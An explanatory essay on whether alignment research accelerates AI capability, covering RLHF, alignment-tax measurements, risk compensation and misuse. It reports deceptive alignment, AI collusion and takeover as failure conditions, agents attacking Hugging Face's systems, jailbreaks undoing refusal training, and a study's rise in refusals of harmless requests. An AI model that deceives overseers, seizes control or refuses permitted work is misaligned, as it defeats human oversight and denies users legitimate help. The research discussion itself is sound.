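A later paper, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), turns a similar trade into a fixed rule for a fund that pays for alignment research. Under simplifying assumptions, it derives a maximum correlation between the funded work and general capability, above which the leaked capability does more harm than the safety work does good. The maximum is higher when the fund gets more safety per unit of leakage, and lower when safety is further behind. To leave a margin for error, the fund would pay only for projects that measure below a stricter limit. Outsiders could check such a rule, which would preserve much of what Hendrycks wants, but it would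 allow the modest externalities that Christiano thinks are worth accepting.

The loss from following a fixed rule depends on these same externalities. Gan tests rules under which a laboratory commits to constant shares of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research will work. The laboratory loses little by committing unless safety work also advances capability, which makes it much more valuable to learn how large the spillover is. These results come from one scenario with assumed risks, but they suggest that case-by-case judgement is most useful for techniques that affect both safety and capability, like those discussed here.

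### The limits Christiano sets

Christiano thought that agents were safer than equally capable single models, because people can follow the steps agents take, and he tentatively guessed that improving agents was good overall. But he called himself ambivalent, would have hesitated to speed up their development for safety's sake, and strongly discouraged other people from trying. Capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so one more person would have changed little, which means that both d and q in the test were small.

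He was much more confident about publishing what agents can and cannot do. His self-described wild guess was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration it caused. Developers already know roughly how good their models are, while governments and the public mostly do not, so publication should improve the response to AI more than it speeds up AI. This benefit doesn't require agents to be safer than other systems, and it would count as an extra gain on the left side of the test.

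He also does not think that acceleration is harmless in general. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he wrote that people who care about existential safety should want a slower and smoother deployment of AI. He considered safety-minded companies' deliberate work to advance capabilities a far bigger issue than the side effects of safety research. He thought OpenAI, where he used to work, was probably making the world less safe. He expected Anthropic's effect to be good on balance, because it accelerated AI less and had a better claim to be safer than its rivals, but he felt "significant unease" about the plan and would not have pursued it himself. Conjecture asked why he wouldn't, if the expected effect was good. He had already partly answered this in his comment, which mentioned moral intuitions as well as expected effects.

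### Momentum

Christiano's overhang argument requires that progress made now slows progress later. Conjecture argues that early progress speeds up later progress, because its effects compound. In its example, a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year to more than $12 billion after ten years.

This example is misleading. Suppose total investment would otherwise have been $100 billion (an invented figure), also growing by 20% a year. After ten years, it would be $619 billion without the discovery and about $632 billion with it, which is still a difference of 2%. At 20% annual growth, investment grows by 2% in about 40 days, so the discovery makes it reach each level about 40 days earlier, both next year and ten years from now.

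In the comments, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, made this point about exponential growth. He said that a discovery shortens the time to powerful AI by however long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and that compounding does not add to this. The reasoning holds for any growth curve, even one steeper than an exponential, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. In Christiano's terms, r is then zero, so the total loss stays at one day. Shah also objected to the graph Conjecture had used, in which a supposedly small increase covered a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe.

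A better version of the momentum objection is that an early success speeds up later progress too. An impressive demonstration may attract investors and companies that would otherwise have stayed out for years, and Conjecture says that chain of thought did this by making models more useful and more obviously powerful. In that case r would be negative, and a high v would make the loss worse because the extra days lost would be the valuable late ones. With r at −0.5 and v at 2, speeding up by a day would lose the equivalent of two present days. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this kind of loss in a race between developers. If progress is twice as fast, AI systems at each level can help with safety research for only half as long before others replace them.

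Christiano admitted that the question was not completely straightforward, but he thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI favoured his side, and said he had not seen the opposite case properly laid out. Early investment is hard to repeat, because spending then has to grow from a higher base. He also thought that the people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add relatively little.

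The only data in the exchange give him limited support. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in AI, reported preliminary work on past advances in AI and other technologies, in which large advances did not seem to change the percentage rate of later progress. That is evidence against strong momentum, but also against large amounts of time coming back, and it suggests an r near zero. The researcher warned that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it, and that it mostly covered technologies whose growth had not yet begun to slow.

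Another participant said that closing an overhang early would clearly be good if somebody would almost certainly close it eventually, and if closing it early didn't attract investment or lead to further discoveries. Their example was a button that makes half of the remaining capability research happen at once, then stops capability research for as long as that half would have taken. Pressing it would leave the date of dangerous AI unchanged and give everyone longer to study advanced systems. At the other extreme, if an unclosed overhang were the only thing preventing AGI, closing it would simply bring AGI forward. Real cases lie between these two, and the participant thought most were close enough to the bad end to justify caution.

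### Guesses by interested people

Someone can accept all the formulas and still distrust the numbers used in them, since nobody has measured B, r or v. When Shah asked for equations and realistic values, Conjecture replied that producing more of them would not be a good use of its time, because nobody understands AI progress in enough detail. Christiano thinks people should use their best estimates anyway. He argued that withholding information about capabilities could also lead to catastrophe, so there was no safe default. Writing the numbers down at least shows people where they disagree, as it did with B.

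Conjecture shares Hendrycks's worry about motivated reasoning and points to the money, publications and prestige that capability research brings. It adds that a single group can act on an argument for advancing capability without anyone else's agreement, so the most optimistic group may decide for everyone. Conjecture therefore wants the case for advancing capability to be overwhelming, whereas Christiano would ask only that the expected benefits exceed the harms.

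Shah doubted that alignment researchers face these incentives. In his experience, they were more likely to feel uneasy about contributing to a disaster, and their colleagues gave them more credit for safety work than for capability work. He also thought that people had put much more effort into arguing for caution than for speeding up. Another participant disagreed, saying that capability work was much easier to fund and that they had to resist wishful thinking about the risks. Christiano acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his arguments favoured publishing evaluations, which he had helped to start, but said he had chosen that work because he already believed the arguments.

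A bias of this kind matters more when the estimate is close to the point where the answer changes. Christiano's first estimate puts the harm from ordinary safety research at about 1% of its benefit, so he would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 before the research did more harm than good. Even at the top of his original range, he would have to be wrong by a factor of ten. Wishful thinking alone seems unlikely to produce an error that large across a whole field. His overhang calculation has no such margin, because his central guesses put the net harm at exactly zero. If he overestimated r or v even slightly, speeding up agents would do net harm, which only a safety gain could outweigh.

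## The view that alignment and capability advance together, and the dispute over RLHF

In his estimates, Christiano treats the capability gains from alignment research as a drawback, but some people see certain gains as an advantage. If a method makes AI systems both safer and more useful, developers will adopt it for commercial reasons, even if they care little about safety. Christiano also worries that an alignment community that avoids every problem whose solution would make AI useful might end up doing no engineering at all and have no practice in making its ideas work.

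Both sides often use RLHF as their example, because it began as alignment research and became a standard part of commercial chatbots.

### A negative alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum many safety researchers use, describes the best case as "No Tax", where aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the same site, argues that a negative tax, where alignment improves performance, would be better still. Competition is pushing companies towards more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. A company indifferent to safety might not bother with an alignment method that had no tax, but it would fall behind its rivals if it skipped one that improved performance. Ideally, a technique would eliminate existential risk and raise capability so much that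 nobody could compete without it.

The post's main evidence is RLHF, which makes models less toxic and better at conversation. The leading companies have all adopted it to some degree. The post also notes that GPT-4 was more useful and better aligned after this kind of training. It does not endorse capability work in general, and it warns against passing off capability gains as safety.

This attitude seems to be common among alignment researchers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 of them. About 70% disagreed with the statement that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capability, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capability are mutually exclusive goals. However, a reader pointed out that both statements are extreme. Someone who is very wary of capability gains could still disagree with the first.

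Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, also supports this view. In *An Alien Mind*, he writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples, RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, show influence in opposite directions. RLHF was alignment work that helped create a product, whereas monitoring became possible because capability researchers had built reasoning models. Only RLHF supports the claim that alignment research pays for itself commercially. Pachocki also thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, so he does not expect the connection to keep AI safe by itself.

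Another example in the 2024 post credits the gains of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to rewarding each step of its reasoning. A reader objected that OpenAI's documentation neither confirmed nor denied this. Pachocki's account undermines the example, because he says OpenAI has tried since o1 not to supervise the reasoning at all.

Other readers questioned the idea of a negative tax. One distinguished alignment work's average effect on an AI system's usefulness from the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI rather than a dangerous one. Alignment work could improve today's products while safe transformative AI remained much harder to build than the dangerous kind, so a negative tax on products is weak grounds for optimism about later systems.

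Another reader said that "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing in the GPT-4 example, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. The training also teaches a model both to answer questions, which makes it more useful, and to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it slightly less useful. It can therefore make the model more useful overall even if the part that prevents misuse has the opposite effect.

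### How RLHF works

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in three steps and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

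1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors and from OpenAI's customers.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
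3. The imitation-trained model then answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to earn higher scores. Researchers call the model that they adjust in this way the policy.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores by treating the gap between two scores as a prediction. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

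1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An output that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

If the policy only chased the score, it could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, so that the policy maximised

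r − β × log(p_new / p_old).

Here p_new is the probability the policy now gives its answer, p_old is the probability the imitation-trained model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The final version also included some of GPT-3's original training, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

RLHF can only teach a model what the contractors' judgements contain. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. During training, the team had contractors put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. The contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

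### The InstructGPT results

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers.

Some of the improvement was in honesty. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. The small model that contractors preferred to GPT-3 was slightly less truthful on a standard test than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so people's preferences are an imperfect guide to truthfulness.

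RLHF also made the models worse at some reading comprehension, common-sense and translation tests, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Mixing the original training into RLHF removed much of the loss without making contractors like the answers less. The resulting models scored slightly lower on these tests than they had before RLHF, but contractors strongly preferred their answers. If customers shared those preferences, RLHF increased the models' commercial value without increasing their general capability, a distinction Hendrycks draws.

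The comparison with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A well-written prompt improved GPT-3's answers considerably, imitation training improved them further, and reinforcement learning improved them again. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the main dispute became how much of the commercial value came from reinforcement learning.

### The disagreement about ChatGPT

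In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because imitation training worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle the obvious problems. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had together sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly.

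Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed sharply. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced capability as much as about $10 billion of additional investment would have. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

Christiano replied that there were other differences. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, its underlying model was stronger than the original GPT-3, and the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He expected that imitation training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also objected that if every important event in AI got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

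Habryka based his $10 billion figure on an estimate of total AI investment for 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion under a very broad definition that included internal spending at companies like Google. He guessed that the total varied by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product to date.

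Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, since it was only 2% to 5% of the total. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka thought it was closer to 8 to 16. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending. He also worried that a race between large companies would make regulation harder, although another participant thought those companies might welcome rules that burdened smaller competitors more.

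These are estimates for the whole of ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect, or roughly four to eight weeks, to RLHF, while Christiano attributed very little to it. If a year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, as in the earlier invented example, and none of the lost time is recovered, losing eight weeks would raise that chance by about 0.15 points and losing 16 weeks would raise it by about 0.3. A lasting safety gain of half a point would outweigh either loss. The dispute about money received most of the attention, but unless a year of preparation lowers the risk by much more than assumed here, the verdict on RLHF depends mostly on whether it brought any lasting safety gain and whether others would have developed it soon anyway.

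### Whether others would have developed it anyway

Christiano had no doubt that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. He thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka did not accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. Anthropic hardly counted as one, since many of its staff came from OpenAI.

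Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in early 2023 and that users knew as Sydney, behaved erratically and sometimes aggressively. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, imitation training, the best available substitute, had produced a commercially unviable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably done the imitation training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, which let users plant pages that influenced its answers. Because of these differences, and because it is uncertain how Microsoft trained Sydney, the case shows little about RLHF.

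If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the people who did so deserve less credit for its benefits as well as less blame for its harms. Habryka recalled defenders of RLHF telling him that nobody else was likely to do the work soon, which would make both its benefits and its harms larger. Christiano replied that the benefit came from doing the work before it mattered commercially, which let his team move on sooner to harder methods. He said companies would have adopted RLHF when they needed it in any case.

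That answer is consistent, but it depends on the harder methods benefiting from the head start. Christiano conceded that most of them did not work well on GPT-3. He had expected debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had achieved little.

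### Better behaviour or hidden faults

Critics also doubt that RLHF makes systems safer, even at a fixed level of capability. People reward answers that look good to them, so the model learns to avoid only the faults that people can recognise, and its improved behaviour may convince developers that the problem is solved. A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* concluded that RLHF makes alignment worse by concealing failures. The reader added that the same method could train spambots to seem human, and that this is probably easier than training a model to catch them.

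Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. RLHF makes such experiments easier because it lets researchers produce realistic cases of a model misleading its overseer. He doubted that leaving superficial faults in place would force companies to look for deeper solutions, since they would apply other quick fixes.

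The evidence supports a real but limited benefit from RLHF. InstructGPT made up information half as often, and this was a real improvement rather than a hidden fault because contractors could compare its answers with the text. There is no such assurance for claims that contractors can't verify. Newer training methods, which usually have an AI system judge behaviour against written principles, have a similar limit. Pachocki describes this training as very effective in the average case but dependent on the situations it covers. When OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, they refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

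The history of RLHF shows that a method from alignment research can become one that nearly all chatbot developers use, but it gives much less reason to expect the same of the next method. RLHF corrected faults that annoyed customers and that contractors could see, so developers had a commercial reason to pay for it. They would not have the same reason to pay for a method that prevented only undetected deception, because deception that nobody detects does not reduce a company's sales.

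### Taxes measured since 2025

RLHF is also only one case, and later measurements of the tax vary widely. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary language model and a version that another team had trained to reason. They then safety-trained the reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, using either immediate refusals or answers with long written reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

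| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model, then immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model, then safety data with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on immediate refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. Training on longer reasoning lowered accuracy by only seven points but removed just half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, the longer reasoning data lowered accuracy on a science test by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers. Simple safety training can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, sometimes without making the model any less harmful. However, the measure of harm was broad and included a request for a Spanish swear word, which has little to do with catastrophic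 risk.

A model can be capable of reasoning and still resist attempts to elicit harmful answers. *What Matters For Safety Alignment? (2026)* compares 32 models, and the three that resisted best were all reasoning models. They came from different developers with different safety training, so the comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause.

Better methods can also lower the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

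max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after).

By this definition the tax can never be negative, because any improvement counts as zero. The method trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, it calculates one adjustment to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. This guarantees no loss only when the steps are very small. But in tests on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average safety scores rose by 28 to 52 points, while average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by between −0.7 and +1.5.

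The safety training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from about 5% to 48%, and adding harmless examples to the training reduced it only to 22%. A customer would notice those refusals even though the mathematics scores stayed the same.

Developers can also intervene before any of this training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. The researchers then described situations in which an AI could deceive people or seek power and asked the models to choose between two actions. The model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model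 trained with them. On questions that none of the documents covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference persisted after standard post-training. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points. That loss is small, but a developer would have to accept it for behaviour that most customers never see. The benefit is also uncertain, because choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

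### Failures that cheap methods share

A low alignment tax makes a method more likely to be used, but a set of low-tax methods may all fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same cases, the ten are no better than one.

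Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to pay the safety tax. The others are:

- very high or suddenly rising capability
- models that pretend early in training to be aligned
- collusion between AI systems
- narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour
- tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do
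- models that apply their alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations

| Technique | Is the tax an obstacle? | Other conditions that defeat it, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | 5 |
| Feedback from an AI instead of people | No | 6 |
| A weaker supervisor training a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Representation engineering (changing how concepts such as honesty are represented inside the model) | No | 2 |
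| Debate | Unclear | 5 |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits up tasks for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one) | Yes | 1 |
| Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals) | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |

The three feedback-based methods with a low alignment tax have almost the same weaknesses, which Dung and Mai trace to the standard training process all three use. The two methods with a high tax avoid most of these weaknesses. If companies choose methods mainly to improve their products, as proponents of a negative tax expect, they may end up with several safeguards that fail together.

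Representation engineering is an exception to the pattern because it takes few resources and has few of the weaknesses. The assessments are also theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. They discuss deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification but don't count them in their table. Counting them would raise the technique's total from one to three. Nobody has used iterated amplification or Scientist AI to build a leading system, so their faults have had little chance to show up in practice.

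Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less competitive pressure than companies, could pursue the expensive methods. They also want companies to study whether debate can be combined with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, while representation engineering could cover most of debate's weaknesses. Both techniques would still fail if models applied their alignment training dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai find this weakness in every technique they assessed except Scientist AI.

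## The view that safety gains can be spent on speed or turned to misuse

A method with a low alignment tax is likely to be used, but risk may not fall even if the method works. The fixed-capability comparison leaves out developers' choice of how capable to make their systems. If a safety advance makes them comfortable building or releasing a stronger system, the extra capability may cancel some or all of the safety gain. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably may also help people who want to do harm.

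### A single developer

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safer product by using it more dangerously. The best-known example is Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully.

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to a single AI developer. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses a level of capability, C. The chance that no catastrophe follows is e^(−C/S). A catastrophe is worth nothing to the developer, and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the AI. Its expected payoff is therefore

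e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

which is highest when C = S − k, as long as S is greater than k.

Suppose k is 10 (an invented figure). If S is 10 or less, the developer releases nothing and survival is certain. If S is 20, it chooses a capability of 10 and the chance of survival is 61%. If S is 40, it chooses 30 and the chance falls to 47%. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here because the developer responds by taking a risk it would otherwise have declined. If the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, so that k is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work people do. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if the developer thinks life without AI is even worse than a catastrophe.

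These results rely on the strong assumption that extra capability is always worth more to the developer, without limit. Aviation shows what happens when there is a limit. Nobody would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements must have increased the number of crashes by making flight worthwhile. Later improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because passengers would gain very little from flying faster and more recklessly.

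Compensation should therefore be large where safety concerns are holding people back a lot. That may explain why the evidence for it is strong among NASCAR drivers, who can often win by going slightly faster, while many studies in other areas have found little or none. One reader of the post argued that AI developers were not showing any "meaningful restraint", so they had little restraint to give up and safety work was simply good. The author largely agreed but expected developers to show more restraint as systems became more dangerous. Developers' pauses in 2026 suggest that this change has begun.

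### Two competing developers

Competition gives developers a further reason to use a safety gain to increase performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this in a 2022 working paper, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains. The model's two main variables are safety, or how likely a developer is to avoid a disaster, and performance, which helps the developer beat its rivals. A curve shows the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety insight shifts the curve so that a system with the same performance is safer than before. But it also makes higher performance less risky, so developers who want to win may raise performance until the safety benefit is gone.

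A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. It uses a simplified version of the payoff in *Safety and performance with competing managers*. If there is no disaster, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A disaster costs each of them d. With N as the chance that neither causes a disaster, developer 1 expects

N × p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) − (1 − N) × d,

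where p₁ and p₂ are the two developers' performance levels.

Each developer can release a cautious system with a performance of 1 or a bold one with a performance of 3, which beats a cautious rival 75% of the time. The cautious system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the bold one has a 20% chance. With d = 1, a disaster is as bad for a developer as winning is good. If both are cautious, each has an expected payoff of 0.44. A developer that switched to the bold system would lower its expected payoff to 0.37, so both stay cautious and the total risk of disaster is 4%.

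Then a safety insight halves the risk of both systems, to 1% and 10%. Two cautious developers would now expect 0.47 each, but either could get 0.56 by switching to the bold system. Once one has switched, the other does better by switching too. Both release the bold system, and the total risk rises to 19%. Each developer now expects about 0.22, half of what it expected before the insight, but neither can do better by being cautious alone.

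The table shows the total risk under different conditions, including a larger insight that cuts both risks to a tenth of their original level.

| Condition | Before the insight | Risks halved | Risks cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers ignore disasters (d = 0) | 36% | 19% | 4% |
| A disaster is as bad as winning is good (d = 1) | 4% | 19% | 4% |
| Liability makes a disaster three times as costly (d = 3) | 4% | 2% | 4% |
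| A law bans the bold system | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |

Safety research helps most reliably in the first row, where the developers are reckless. They already release the boldest system they can, so they can't use the insight to gain more performance. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same conclusion about developers at what it calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. However, if the safety advance also helps researchers push the boundary outward, as techniques like chain of thought may, it says some compensation will occur even there, though probably less than elsewhere.

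The jump from 4% to 19% is not typical. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because in the 2022 model it requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The usual result is a smaller benefit, or none. The example makes a rise easy because it halves the risk of both systems and offers only two to choose from, so a small change in incentives causes a large change in behaviour.

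The result also depends on how much performance matters for winning. If the bold system beat a cautious rival only 60% of the time, neither developer would switch after the risks were halved, and total risk would fall to 2%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a larger difference to the chance of victory. The competitors' relative positions matter too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states and finds that a hostile state that is only slightly behind may cut corners on safety to win, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

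### Safety floors and liability

In the example, the usual government remedies for compensation, setting a safety floor or making developers pay for harm, work only partly. With a liability of 3, halving the risks also halves the total. But when the risks fall to a tenth, the bold system becomes safe enough that both developers release it despite the liability, and the total returns to 4%. A law against releasing any system with more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster would have the same effect, since the bold system would pass once its risk was 2%.

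A limit on risk therefore stops developers from exceeding it, but they can still use a safety gain to move closer to it. A limit on capability would turn the whole gain into lower risk, as the last row shows, but people would lose whatever good the bold system could have done. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests such a limit, along with policies that make life without more advanced AI more attractive to developers. Rules also have to be strong enough. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two actors who each decide how much to invest in performance and safety, and argues that weak regulation can make matters worse.

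Developers may instead spend some capability gains on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer in a hurry. Capability research can increase this developer's safety budget, because extra usefulness matters less once it has plenty and it can give some up. Competition affects whether this happens. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but may raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are fewer competitors. A technique that raises capability could therefore increase safety spending in a market with two developers but reduce it in a market with ten.

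### Earlier and wider release

Developers can also compensate by releasing a system sooner or to more people. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have led to this by making models reliable enough for some companies to feel comfortable releasing more capable ones. That would be a separate downside from any speed-up in research, which Christiano and Habryka argued about.

The danger is greater when a system seems safer than it is. In the single-developer model, with k at 10 and S at 20, a developer that judged the risk correctly would choose a capability of 10, leaving a 61% chance of survival. If it believed that people had done twice as much safety work as they had, it would choose a capability of 30, and the chance would fall to 22%. The hidden faults that critics of RLHF worry about could cause this kind of mistake.

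Much safety work instead makes developers see more risk. Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, for example, give them a reason to hold back. The reader who doubted that developers were showing restraint also argued that technical research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* raises a different worry that safety research may hold back careful companies while reckless ones ignore it. For example, a careful company may refuse profitable contracts on safety grounds and then have less to invest. This argument fails where the alignment tax is negative, because reckless companies would adopt the safer method too.

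Nobody in this debate has shown how strongly AI developers respond to safety gains. The evidence cited comes from roads and racetracks, and *Notes on risk compensation* takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI. The effect would be hard to measure, because an outsider would need to know what a company would have released without the safety advance. The response may also take years, so a researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a safety paper has learned little. Until developers do respond, accidents are less likely, so the post recommends safety work that developers will take a long time to offset. It also recommends work that makes the systems they were going to release anyway much safer without doing the same for stronger systems they are holding back.

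### Obedient systems and harmful users

A developer that doesn't use its safety gains to move faster may still make misuse easier. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss future AI systems that surpass people at virtually every intellectual task. If such a system has goals its designers did not intend, it may try to take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it reliably does what some group of people wants, that group could use it to dominate everyone else. Alignment makes such catastrophic misuse more feasible because a group would struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan with a system it could not direct.

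Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat whether alignment raises the risk of misuse as an empirical question about particular techniques, and conclude that several influential ones probably do raise it. They do not think the risk follows from the meaning of alignment, because a system that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave out nobody who could be exploited. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a partly aligned system might be safe from takeover without giving anyone enough control for catastrophic misuse, though the reverse is possible too.

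One group of methods trains a model on feedback, such as feedback from people in RLHF or from an AI system in constitutional AI. These methods make models more helpful and honest, including towards someone who wants to build a weapon. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Anyone who can retrain a model can also use feedback to give it harmful aims. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced constitutional AI in 2022 and acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

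Representation engineering, which did fairly well in Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques, has a similar weakness. It can make a model more or less honest, and more or less inclined to seek power. For now, it mostly requires access that only a model's designers have, unless someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct its goals, is useful if the designers made a mistake but dangerous if the wrong people do the correcting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about designers as well as users, since a government or a company's leaders could order designers to change a system's aims.

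As with the speed-up from RLHF, safety researchers deserve less of the blame if companies would have developed these methods anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and do not recommend abandoning alignment. Even if every technique raised the risk of misuse, any that reduced the risk of takeover by more would still be worth using.

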